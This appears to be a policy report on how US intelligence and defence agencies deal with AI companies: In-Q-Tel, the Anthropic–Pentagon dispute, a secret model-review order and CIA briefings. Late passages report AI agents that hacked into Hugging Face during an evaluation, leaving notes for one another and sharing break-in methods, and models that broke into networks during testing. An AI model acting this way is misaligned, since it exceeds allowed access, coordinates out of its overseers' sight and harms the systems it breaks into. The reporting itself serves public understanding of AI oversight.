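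In-Q-Tel then arranges a pilot, a trial with the people who would use the product. One of its companies, Altaeros, built an uncrewed blimp that carries a communications antenna. The blimp tore apart on its demonstration flight in front of observers from an agency that In-Q-Tel would not name. The agency suggested stronger fabric from one of the military's two suppliers, and the next version worked. A start-up selling on its own would have struggled to get those observers to attend, let alone learn from them where to buy the fabric. In-Q-Tel judges itself by how many pilots it arranges and how many lead to "adoptions", where an agency keeps using the product.

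The best-known adoption is of Keyhole's zoomable map of the Earth. In-Q-Tel invested in Keyhole in 2003, when the company wanted to build a tool for the National Imagery and Mapping Agency, now the NGA. In-Q-Tel says the agency was using it to support troops in Iraq within weeks. Google then bought Keyhole and released the product as Google Earth in 2005. Keyhole already had commercial customers, and Google might have bought it without In-Q-Tel's investment, so crediting the CIA with Google Earth would overstate its role.

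Critics complain that In-Q-Tel does not follow the normal procurement rules, that some of its board members have had ties to companies it backed, and that its chief executive earns $2 million at a nonprofit. Gordon replied to German that the head of Northrop Grumman earns far more and that reporters never write about what exists because of the fund. This is a fair answer on the salary but leaves open whether board members have steered public money towards companies they were connected with. The CIA created In-Q-Tel to get around the procurement rules, and Michael Crow, who chairs the board, remembers administrators who wanted to kill the idea for that reason.

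The public also can't easily tell what the money buys. Some of the companies are secret, and so is the total invested. German estimated from 25 years of tax filings that the total was at least $1.8 billion. Counting adoptions is a sensible way to judge such a fund, but only people with clearances can check the count.

Other investors watch In-Q-Tel's choices closely. The fund says that commercial investors usually put in about $40 for each dollar of its own. Paul Kwan of the venture firm General Catalyst, which has invested alongside it, called its vetting a "giant proctology exam" that was worth enduring for the stamp of approval. The ratio doesn't prove that In-Q-Tel attracted the other money, since any fund that picks good companies will see others invest in them too. But if investors do follow its lead, the intelligence agencies influence which companies grow, and the investors can't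 ask the secret customers whether they like the product. The best reply to that last concern is that In-Q-Tel's vetting is unusually thorough, so its approval still gives investors useful information about a company.

### The Defense Innovation Unit

The Pentagon opened its own office in Silicon Valley, the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), in 2015. DIU pays companies for prototypes and takes no shares in them. It publishes a short description of a problem, companies respond with a few pages or slides, and it invites the best to pitch. The winner signs an Other Transaction agreement to build a prototype. If the prototype succeeds, the military can place a much larger order without another competition. Lauren Dailey, who doubted that the Pentagon mattered much as a customer in Silicon Valley, worked at DIU and helped devise this method.

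In March 2025 DIU chose Scale AI to lead Thunderforge, a project that uses AI agents in military planning, with Microsoft and Anduril among the partners. This also made Scale AI a broker, since it would fit other firms' technology into a system for commanders. DIU publishes most of the problems it wants companies to solve, so it suits needs that the Pentagon is willing to disclose, and In-Q-Tel can handle the ones kept secret.

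### How Claude reached classified users

In-Q-Tel was an early backer of Palantir, which has since become a go-between itself. Palantir's 2024 deal with Anthropic and Amazon Web Services put Claude inside its AI Platform, software for searching and analysing an organisation's data. An analyst would ask a question there and get an answer Claude had helped write. When they announced the deal that November, Anthropic and Palantir said the platform ran in an environment accredited at level 6.

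From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national-security customers, including through partners' platforms. Its usage policy was looser than the public one and allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. It still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, meaning the use of weapons that choose and attack targets without human involvement.

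The platform partners had agreed to this policy, so Anthropic's limits applied to the military through someone else's contract. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them and could not see what the military asked Claude. The software gave each request a risk score, but Anthropic could not read the scores and the scoring could not block anything. Anthropic would have learned of a military user's violation only if someone told the company.

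### The quarrel over "all lawful uses"

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began negotiating directly about adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's own platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. On January 9, 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include "any lawful use" wording.

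Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out its reasons on February 26 in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He argued that current models were not reliable enough to control fully autonomous weapons, and he had offered to help the Pentagon improve them. He also objected to the word "lawful", because a promise to obey the law would still allow the surveillance he feared most. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

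The Pentagon held that a supplier should have no veto over lawful military decisions. Emil Michael, its technology chief, said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told him on December 4 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. If he remembered this correctly, the arrangement was poorly suited to war, because even an exception that Anthropic was happy to grant might come too late. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute makes a similar case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026). He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier of critical AI keeping control over lawful uses and leaving commanders uncertain of what they can do.

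Michael was most alarmed when Anthropic asked Palantir whether Claude had been used in the American operation that captured Nicolás Maduro in Venezuela in early January. *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) reports that Anthropic described the inquiry as routine, while Palantir and the Pentagon took it as a possible threat to their access. Michael imagined the software refusing to work during the next raid. He went to warn Hegseth that the Pentagon had no alternative to Claude, which until recently had been the only model authorised for classified use.

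On February 24 Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave him until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the Pentagon's terms. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused, pointing out that one threat implied Claude was dangerous and the other implied it was essential.

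More than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company, including work unrelated to defence. Michael's four-page risk assessment was dated March 2, three days after both announcements. On March 4, the day the formal letter arrived, Michael emailed Amodei about their draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

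No contract followed. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) offered to keep supplying the models at nominal cost while the military switched away from them. He also apologised for the tone of a leaked message in which he had told staff that some of the Pentagon's and OpenAI's statements about their new deal with each other were lies. More than 100 corporate customers told Anthropic they were worried about the consequences of working with it. Trade associations told the court that their members faced cancelled contracts and had to re-engineer products that contained Claude.

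### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had relied on two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge his use of them in separate courts. One law, which dates from a 2010 effort to protect the Pentagon's computer systems, covers suppliers through whom an adversary might sabotage or subvert those systems. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that Hegseth had used this law illegally. She found that he and the President had punished Anthropic for criticising the government, in violation of the First Amendment, and had given the company no fair chance to respond. By then the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic had a back door into its deployed models. It conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin also found it hard to believe that officials saw Anthropic as a saboteur when they were discussing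 how to work with it on Mythos. She left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

The other law was the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and challenges under it go to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. On September 25 that court ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority held that the department had "ample support" for concluding that further use of Claude in its systems posed a risk the law covers. At the hearing in May, the two judges who later formed the majority had suggested that an unpredictable product and a lack of trust in its maker were reason enough, Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported. Judge Karen Henderson, who had criticised Hegseth's decision at that hearing, dissented.

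Unpredictability is an equally good reason to be careful with any AI model, including those that replaced Claude, so the case against Anthropic in particular rests on trust. The Pentagon can reasonably argue that trust matters more when nobody can fully inspect the product. But Lin found no sign in the government's files that anyone had seen Anthropic as a supply-chain risk until the argument became public, and the Pentagon had praised the company for two years while the same restrictions were in force. Her account of the motive is more convincing, whether or not the 2018 law allowed Hegseth to act on that motive.

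On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists the case as still open in November. For now, the appeals ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its systems, but Lin's ruling struck down the order that contractors stop dealing with Anthropic altogether.

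### What each side could see and stop

| Party | What it supplied | What it could see | What it could stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The model and a usage policy | Nothing that users typed | Deliveries of new models, but not a model already in use |
| Palantir and Amazon | Secure platforms and a contract with the government | How Claude fitted into their software; how much of the users' work they saw is not public | Access through their own platforms |
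| The Pentagon | Users and data | Its own use of Claude, but not how the model reached an answer | Any use of Claude on its systems |

Michael feared that Anthropic might shut down its model, but Lin found it undisputed that the company could not reach, change or switch off a model after delivering it. Cloud providers and the Pentagon also test each new version before anyone uses it. Michael had more reason to worry about refusals, because the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had used the commercial version of Claude in 2025 and found that it refused some requests. He also said a developer might "poison the model" before handing it over. Testing might miss that, but he would face the same problem with OpenAI or Google.

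Working through a broker made the misunderstanding more likely. Anthropic had to ask Palantir what the military had done with Claude, and the Pentagon then judged Anthropic's loyalty by the question it had asked Palantir. The court record does not show whether the executive who asked was worried about Claude's competence, the law or the ethics of the raid. Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic did not object to Claude's use in the raid. It is not known how Palantir described the question to the Pentagon, and the wording may have mattered a good deal.

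After the break between Anthropic and the Pentagon, Palantir had to remove Claude from its Maven targeting system, which contained prompts and workflows built with the model, according to Reuters' *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* (2026). Scientific American explained that the military would have to remove Claude from each system separately and that any replacement would need new security approval. Palantir still kept the Pentagon as a customer. Semafor's *Pentagon reportedly adopts Palantir as main AI system* (2026) described how the Pentagon reportedly made Maven a "program of record" in March, which makes it easier for the whole military to adopt. Maven was already widely used, so the Pentagon might have done this without the dispute.

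Michael told Vincent (*DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026) that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models by September, and that Palantir's share had moved months earlier. He also said that Maven's users liked the newer ChatGPT much better than Claude, though he was not a neutral judge. Using several models makes the Pentagon less dependent on any one developer, but if users reach all of them through Maven, it still depends on a single company, now Palantir.

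The platform also determines how much users can do with a model. One official told Vincent that at home, with a personal Claude subscription, he could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. He blamed GenAI.mil, which did not let him build agents or connect the AI to his inbox.

### People who belong to both sides

Former officials can also act as brokers, as can think-tank staff who take government jobs. Paul Nakasone, a retired general, led the NSA and Cyber Command until February 2024 and joined OpenAI's board and its safety and security committee that June. OpenAI wanted his knowledge of cyber threats, while critics such as Edward Snowden saw his appointment as a sign that the company was drawing close to the surveillance agencies. Nakasone can tell the other directors which dangers officials take seriously without revealing secrets, and officials who once worked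 for him will probably return his calls. The law barred him from lobbying the Pentagon for two years after he retired, but advising a company on how Pentagon officials think is not lobbying. There is no public evidence that he has won OpenAI a contract.

In June 2025, four technology executives moved in the other direction, joining the Army Reserve as lieutenant colonels while keeping their civilian jobs. They were Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, OpenAI's then product chief Kevin Weil, and its former research chief Bob McGrew. The Army expected about 120 hours a year from each and said they would stay out of decisions affecting their own companies. The arrangement gives the Army advice it could never afford to hire. The rule can keep Sankar out of decisions to buy Palantir's software, but he can still bring what he learns about the Army's plans to his job there.

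Former officials can also support a company publicly, such as by filing court briefs, which anyone can read, unlike their private phone calls to old colleagues. In the D.C. Circuit, Leon Panetta, who once ran both the CIA and the Pentagon, joined the Institute for Security and Technology in a brief supporting Anthropic. Former civilian heads of the armed services filed another, according to the docket at the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse.

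### Gladstone AI

Gladstone AI carried information between the two sides but did not supply any models. In 2022, the State Department hired this small consultancy for about $250,000 to study how advanced AI might threaten national security. Its report, *An Action Plan to Increase the Safety and Security of Advanced AI*, came out in March 2024 and drew on conversations with more than 200 people, including staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta. Some of those staff confided worries about their employers' safety and security. The report recommended sweeping controls, including a legal limit on the computing power anyone could use to train a model. The State Department did not adopt the report as its own view.

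An engineer who thinks her employer is careless takes a risk if she calls a government office. A contractor such as Gladstone can promise to keep her name out of its report and combine her account with others. Officials hear things this way that no company would put in a briefing. But they cannot tell from anonymous remarks how many people share a concern, or what Gladstone heard and left out. The firm also trained government staff in AI, so a report that alarmed officials could bring it more business. Gladstone's evidence was enough to justify a closer look at security inside the labs, but not to show how bad that security was.

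### What the broker gains

A broker knows more about the deal than either client because it has heard what the agency needs and seen how well the product works, while the agency and the company each know mainly their own side. It also benefits when they agree. For example, Palantir earns revenue, and In-Q-Tel can count another adoption. A broker that earns nothing if negotiations fail has a reason to play down problems that might prevent a deal.

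The 2024 announcement about Claude is a mild example. It promised faster analysis and better-informed decisions and referred to responsible AI, but did not mention the two uses that Anthropic's policy prohibited. Palantir had accepted the policy, and a press release need not list contract terms. Still, the clause that later wrecked the relationship attracted little attention while everyone was pleased with the product, and led to a serious dispute only when Anthropic and the Pentagon negotiated directly.

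In-Q-Tel has less reason than Palantir to push a bad product, because profit is not its main goal and it will need the same agencies next year. Concern for reputation restrains any broker that hopes to make many deals, but not a fraudulent seller who plans to make one and disappear. Agencies can protect themselves by having their own staff test products, as the Pentagon does with new models. This is harder for a developer, which usually can't see the classified work. It could ask for a contract that requires the broker to report certain uses, or ask that one of its own employees with a security clearance be allowed to see the work.

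Either side can also try to do without the broker. In May, the Pentagon announced agreements with OpenAI, Google and six other companies, which now negotiate their terms with it directly. They still need secure places to run their models, and several of the eight, including Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, rent such places to others.

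## What passes directly between AI companies and agencies in secret?

AI companies and agencies directly exchange some of the most valuable information either side has. The companies show the government models they have not yet released, and the CIA reportedly gives leading companies secret intelligence about AI in China. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, covers these unreleased models. The order is public, but the White House has not published the detailed rules officials wrote to carry it out.

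### What Executive Order 14409 allows

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave officials 60 days to create a classified benchmark and a voluntary framework. The benchmark measures how well an AI model can hack, and a model that passes a classified threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". Developers can use the framework to show such models to the government. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA (the civilian cybersecurity agency) were in charge of both.

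The NSA's director decides whether a model is covered, after consulting the White House's cyber and science advisers and the head of CISA. Officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company may not learn how its model scored. Under the order's wording, only hacking ability counts, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not be covered.

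A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building is likely to qualify. It can then give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. These organisations get the model early so that they can use it to protect critical infrastructure. The public may not get it until some time later.

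The order's licensing clause provides only that nothing in that section authorises officials to create a licensing requirement. Many accounts suggest it goes further, and Defense One reported that the order prohibits any mandatory licensing of new models. Congress could still pass a licensing requirement, and agencies keep the powers that other laws give them. The order also creates no right that a company could enforce in court.

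An earlier draft would have given the government 90 days. Trump rejected it hours before a planned signing in May, telling reporters he did not want to endanger America's lead over China. His adviser David Sacks, who reportedly led opposition to the draft, said 30 days would let companies take part without delaying their releases, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*.

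### How one model would go through the review

Suppose an imaginary company, Larkspur, is finishing a model called Heron, which is very good at finding flaws in software. Larkspur plans to give Heron to trusted partners on October 1 and to sell it to everyone three weeks later.

1. **The question.** In August, Larkspur asks the government whether Heron is likely to be covered. The company can't work this out for itself, because the tests and the threshold are secret.
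2. **The decision.** Government testers run Heron through the benchmark. They might ask it to find a hidden flaw in a program and write code that breaks in through it. The NSA's director decides that Heron is covered.
3. **Access.** Larkspur can withdraw at this point. If it continues, it hands Heron over on September 1, and the testers have 30 days to find out what Heron can do and how easily someone could get around its safeguards.
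4. **Partners.** Larkspur and the government agree on who else should have Heron early, perhaps a large bank, an electricity company and the maker of a popular operating system. From October 1 these partners use it to find and fix flaws in their own systems. A clearinghouse led by the Treasury, which the order also set up, coordinates the search so that they don't all hunt for the same flaws.
5. **Release.** In late October Larkspur puts Heron on sale. Under the order, it needs nobody's permission.

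The order does not explain how officials can judge Heron before Larkspur gives them full access. Presumably the company would give them limited access first.

Suppose that on September 28 the testers discover that Heron can shut down a common type of power station. Under the order, they can ask Larkspur to fix the problem or wait, and Larkspur can refuse. But the government has other powers. In June 2026, it put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that this effectively took both models off the market until Anthropic had worked with officials to strengthen their security. Parts of the NSA also temporarily lost access to Mythos 5, according to Defense One. Larkspur's managers would surely think of that case before refusing.

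### The unpublished framework

The White House said in early August that it had completed the framework by the deadline. According to The Next Web, the benchmark and the threshold are classified, and the framework is unclassified but has not been published.

On August 4, officials presented the framework to companies that included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Some had already seen a draft and sent back changes. Officials did not let anyone at the meeting scan or photograph the final document, so the companies have been relying largely on memory (Axios, *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines*, 2026). Outsiders know about its contents from people who were there or who heard about it from others. The table compares the order with descriptions of the framework in the Axios article and in Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private.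 Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (2026).

| | The order | The framework, by these accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Any model whose hacking ability passes the threshold | Closed, state-of-the-art models that pose a national-security risk, with neither term clearly defined |
| Timing | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model | Up to 30 days before release, when the model is almost ready to launch |
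| Reviewers | The NSA's director decides what is covered | Officials from several agencies |
| Security | "Appropriate" protections, to be worked out | High-security storage, detailed access logs, limits on use by the company's own staff |
| Public reports of accidents | No provision | No provision |

Nolan reports that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, but this does not show that any of them submitted a model under it. Defense One noted at the end of August that the NSA deputy director's remarks in Bethesda did not establish that the programme was fully running or that anyone had used it.

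Officials were certainly reviewing models in some form. They worked closely with OpenAI before it released GPT-5.6 in July, and Google gave them its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release. Meta was slower to join. In June the White House publicly urged it to submit its models, as OpenAI, Google and others had, according to Hale (2026) in *White House calls on Meta to submit AI models for review*.

The civilian side of model testing has become harder to follow too. In a June letter, Senator Budd asked about reports that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, had been ordered to stop publishing its findings (Senator Budd's office, 2026). By November the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and its officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety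 are reporting* (2026). The centre may still do good technical work, but a company would have less reason to see it as separate from the President's staff.

Attempts to get the framework released have failed so far. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported on September 10 that it was still unpublished. That month the government reached an agreement with the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project, which had sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act. The White House cyber office then declined to release the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

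### How voluntary is the review?

In the December 6 article that disclosed the requested pause in cryptography research, VandeHei also reported that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models". He compared the NSA's role to a "secret regulatory regime". He did not name the models, give the officials' reasons or say who had told him.

The June case fits "pulled back", and Mythos 5 and Fable 5 may be two of the models VandeHei meant. "Rejected" is harder to reconcile with the order, under which officials don't approve or reject anything. Officials may have told a company that its model was too dangerous to release, and the company may have agreed. Or they may have turned a model down only for the government's own use, as any customer might. VandeHei's account is broadly credible because the government had already done something similar in public, but it is too vague to show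 how often this happens or whether any company objected.

Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, thought from the start that the order was coercive. He pointed out that the NSA can label a model as covered using a test that the developer can't see or contest. "You can decline the program," he wrote. "You can't decline the label." He is right about models already on sale, which the NSA can obtain like any other customer, but the agency can't easily test an unreleased model that the developer refuses to share. The order also attaches no legal duty to the label, though some customers or insurers might treat it as a warning if it became public.

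The law firm Ropes & Gray expects the pressure to join a voluntary scheme to come from other companies as well as the government. If most developers join, people start to regard joining as the minimum that a careful company does, and a company that stays out may damage its reputation. Adam Thierer of R Street, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, already calls the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime".

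The best evidence that the scheme is voluntary would be a company that refused and suffered no harm, but no such company is known. Meta resisted for a while but attended the August meeting. Any company considering a refusal knows about the export controls and about the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic in their contract dispute. Even if no official makes a threat, it is reasonable to doubt that a company that sells to the government feels free to refuse.

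### Should the tests be secret?

There are good reasons to keep the benchmark secret. If the test problems were public, developers could train their models on them, and a high score would no longer show real skill. A company that knew the exact threshold could adjust a model to score just below it. Some of the problems may use unfixed software flaws or techniques that the NSA uses against foreign networks.

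There is also a case for giving the job to the NSA. VandeHei argues that no other federal agency has the skill and staff both to test the best models and to handle an encryption crisis. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says early access could help agencies find vulnerabilities and possible misuses before a model is released. It also warns that federal systems full of details about unreleased models would attract spies and hackers.

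But none of this justifies hiding the framework. An attacker would gain little from reading how the government chooses trusted partners, how long it may keep a copy of a model, or what happens to a company that withdraws. Developers also need a clear definition of the models they should submit. One person in the industry told Axios that the government's definition amounts to telling companies that they will know a new frontier model when they make one. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that wants enforceable federal rules, said that "if only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work."

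Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to catch. The NSA helps set the threshold and then decides which models pass it. A memo in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) warns that the agency might hold up a harmless model or clear a dangerous one, which would then go on sale without the safeguards it needs. Developers can't check whether the NSA treats them all alike, which gives them less reason to take part.

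The memo proposes that federally funded research centres with cleared staff, such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, run the tests. They would report whether a model exceeded the threshold, fell short of it or was too close to call, and the NSA's director would still decide. The memo suggests budgeting $30 million to $75 million for the first year. This seems good value, since the centres can't depend on AI companies for money and could catch technical errors without revealing the tests. But they depend on the Pentagon, so they would be a weak check on an official who wanted to punish or favour a company. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsors a bill on frontier AI, wants a civilian agency to be in charge of oversight, "where it can be seen and questioned".

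Even a better test would miss some of the danger if it came too late. In July OpenAI confirmed that its models had hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's security researchers traced the incident to early May, when AI agents that were evaluating an unreleased model began leaving notes for one another and sharing partial ways to break into systems. A review that starts when a model is almost ready to launch would not have prevented this. The reported limits on use by a company's own staff would not have prevented it either, because they would apply during the review and the trouble began earlier, during the company's testing.

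### Who gets the advantage of early access?

Smaller developers complain that the government designed the framework with a few large companies. A source told Nolan that only a handful of companies were present when officials discussed it. Semafor pointed out that companies that hadn't been briefed might have to decide whether to join before they knew the terms.

The reported exclusion of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, spares their makers a review that might slow them down, but customers may prefer a closed model that seems to have government approval. The exclusion is odd as a security measure, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have copied, while a company can withdraw a closed model or add safeguards after release. It also leaves out the Chinese open-weight models that worry US officials most, although their makers would probably not have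 submitted them anyway. On the day officials told developers about the exclusion, the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, said he wanted the whole world to adopt American open-source AI, according to Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026).

The choice of trusted partners could matter more than the tests. A bank that gets a model like Heron before its competitors can fix its systems first, and a security firm can start building products with it. The order contains no criteria for choosing partners. The Federation of American Scientists memo gives a precedent from 2021, when CISA set up a group to share information about cyber threats. Many of its first members were large technology and security companies such as Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, and CISA's advisers later told the agency to explain more clearly how others could join.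 The memo recommends that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners after public comment.

There is no public evidence that officials have used the framework to favour anyone, but outsiders could hardly find such evidence if it existed, because the partners are not public either. Access would still be selective without the government's involvement. Before the order, Anthropic gave an early version of Mythos to about 150 organisations it had picked itself. Published criteria would be better than either method.

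### What the CIA reportedly tells the companies

The Washington Post reported on December 8, 2026, that the CIA had begun giving leading American AI companies some top-secret intelligence and analysis about AI in China. Its sources were one current and two former officials. One of the former officials said the agency had created a new unit to do this.

According to *China ‘gravely concerned’ by report of CIA intelligence for US AI labs* (Stan, 2026), the briefings cover China's AI strategy, where its work is advancing or struggling, and which American technologies its spies are trying to get. The current official said Congress knew about the arrangement. Two officials said the recipients were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's AI company.

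The Post could not confirm which companies take part or how detailed the intelligence is. The CIA and some of the companies declined to comment, and the other companies and the Director of National Intelligence's office did not respond, according to TechSpot's *The CIA is now briefing OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* (2026). The Post disclosed that it has a content partnership with OpenAI. Articles such as The Express Tribune's *CIA shares secret intelligence on China’s AI efforts with US tech firms* (2026) all rely on the Post's three officials.

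The Post's sources described briefings that contained warnings and assessments. Nothing they said establishes that the CIA has handed over a stolen trade secret, such as a Chinese company's unpublished training method. A warning that Chinese spies want a company's chip designs helps the company protect itself, and American agencies have given such warnings for years. An assessment that Chinese developers are stuck on a particular problem falls between a warning and a trade secret. It contains no formula to copy, but it could save a competitor months of work by suggesting which approaches fail.

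### The rule against spying for commercial advantage

For decades, American presidents and CIA directors held that the agency should not steal foreign companies' secrets to help particular American companies. They thought spies should protect the country rather than individual businesses, and that giving stolen secrets to chosen firms would distort the market at home. President Obama put the rule in writing in a 2014 directive, after failing to persuade China to stop its own industrial espionage.

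President Biden's 2022 order repeated the ban on gathering foreign companies' commercial secrets to give American companies a competitive advantage. The CIA declined to explain to the Post how the briefings fit with this ban, according to Raw Story's *CIA smashes decades-old taboo by sharing top-secret intel with private companies* (2026).

The CIA has two possible answers. Both documents deal with signals intelligence, meaning intercepted communications and similar electronic material, so the 2022 order may not apply if the information came from a human source inside a Chinese laboratory. The rule also concerns why an agency collects information, and the CIA could argue that it spies on Chinese AI to protect national security and only later shares some of what it learns.

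That argument is harder to accept if, as the officials told the Post, the briefings are meant to help American companies keep their lead over China, because a lead over foreign rivals is a competitive advantage. The government would have to argue that in AI, commercial success and national security are now the same thing. That claim has some merit, since the armed forces buy their models from these companies. But the companies also sell the same technology to millions of ordinary customers, and what helps them in one market will help them in the other.

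During the Cold War, the CIA stole plans for Soviet weapons and gave them to American defence contractors, who used them to design better aircraft and missiles. This is a partial precedent for helping OpenAI, but the case needs further argument because those contractors were building weapons for the government and were not competing with the Soviet design bureaus for American customers.

Supporters of changing the ban on economic espionage argue that the United States has been following a rule that its main rival ignores. American officials accuse China of taking microchip designs, genetically modified corn seeds and data on the F-35 fighter. Former officials say that Chinese spies pass such material to Chinese firms, which ultimately answer to the state. In September Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, disclosed that the agency now targets Chinese AI and chip companies, though he did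 not mention sharing the results with American firms. A month later David Cohen, a former deputy director, called in Foreign Affairs for an end to the ban.

Theft by China is a good reason for stronger defences and more warnings, but it does not by itself show that American companies would benefit much from secrets stolen from China. They already lead in AI, and they would find top-secret material awkward to use because the few employees with clearances could not explain to their colleagues why a research project had suddenly changed direction. Chinese counterintelligence might also notice the change and start looking for the source.

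The old worry about distorting the market also remains. Briefing all five of the largest developers avoids choosing between them, but it gives them information that start-ups lack. Ending the ban altogether, as Cohen proposes, would also affect countries other than China. A European AI company could reasonably fear that the CIA might spy on it to benefit an American competitor. An exception limited to companies that work closely with the Chinese state would answer the supporters' main complaint without creating that problem.

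China's foreign ministry said on December 9 that it was "gravely concerned" by the Post's report. Its spokesperson, Mao Ning, accused American agencies of stealing other countries' trade secrets and treating competition as a security issue. She was answering a journalist's question about the story, so her remarks do not confirm it. Given China's own record, the complaint is unlikely to persuade many people in Washington, but it does show that the policy makes it harder for the United States to argue convincingly that it spies only for security while China spies for profit.

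### The NSA's help against foreign spies

The NSA describes its work with AI companies as mainly defensive. In its December 8 statement, quoted by Lotz (2026) in *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*, the agency said that foreign intelligence services were targeting the companies' "models, research, and people". It denied slowing down technology and said its help would let the companies develop their technology securely and at full speed.

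This work has an official basis in a presidential memorandum of June 5, which told the NSA's AI Security Center and several departments to help industry protect data centres and advanced AI. The Congressional Research Service expects that this could include sharing information, testing systems together and giving technical support. The NSA already does similar work with cybersecurity firms. Jami Wise, an official at the agency's China Strategy Center, said in 2024 that the NSA's centre for working with industry had played a key role in stopping foreign hackers from embedding themselves in critical infrastructure (The Washington Times, 2024).

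A company that wants this help has to show the NSA where it is vulnerable. The NSA is also a customer. According to Defense One, the New York Times reported in August that the agency was using Mythos experimentally, partly to see how well it could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks. The NSA also decides whether the company's next model is covered, so a security team may hesitate to report an embarrassing break-in just before the agency reviews a new model. Keeping the NSA's defensive staff separate from its model reviewers would reduce this problem, as would a promise not to use break-in reports against the companies that file them.

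### Asking companies to predict their own dangers

The Intercept found that some Pentagon contracts with AI companies include "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", in which the companies predict what dangers their future products might bring. According to an extract republished by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, the reasoning is that frontier developers can see clearly what technology is coming next and can help the Pentagon "to avoid strategic surprise".

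Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief scientist and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that this was "very concerning". She sees a conflict of interest in letting companies report on the risks of their own products, and thinks independent assessments would serve the public better. She also doubts that these companies are the right ones to ask, since OpenAI and Anthropic had both recently disclosed that their models broke into other companies' networks during testing. In her view, letting AI companies decide questions of risk when lives are at stake is a "subversion of democratic processes".

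The conflict of interest could distort a forecast in either direction. A company might play down a danger to avoid restrictions on its next model, or exaggerate one because it sells the defence against it. The Pentagon should still ask for forecasts, because nobody outside a company knows as much about the model it is training, and an independent assessor can't test a model that doesn't exist yet. Khlaaf's objection is strongest if the forecasts replace independent tests, which the published contract terms don't require.

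The Pentagon could learn how far to trust each company by tracking the accuracy of its forecasts. If a developer predicted in January that its summer model could not break into a well-defended network, government testers could test this when the model arrived. A company that was repeatedly wrong in the direction that suited its business would deserve less trust. Outsiders could not do the same unless the Pentagon published at least some of the old forecasts.

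## How do these routes differ in Britain, China and other countries?

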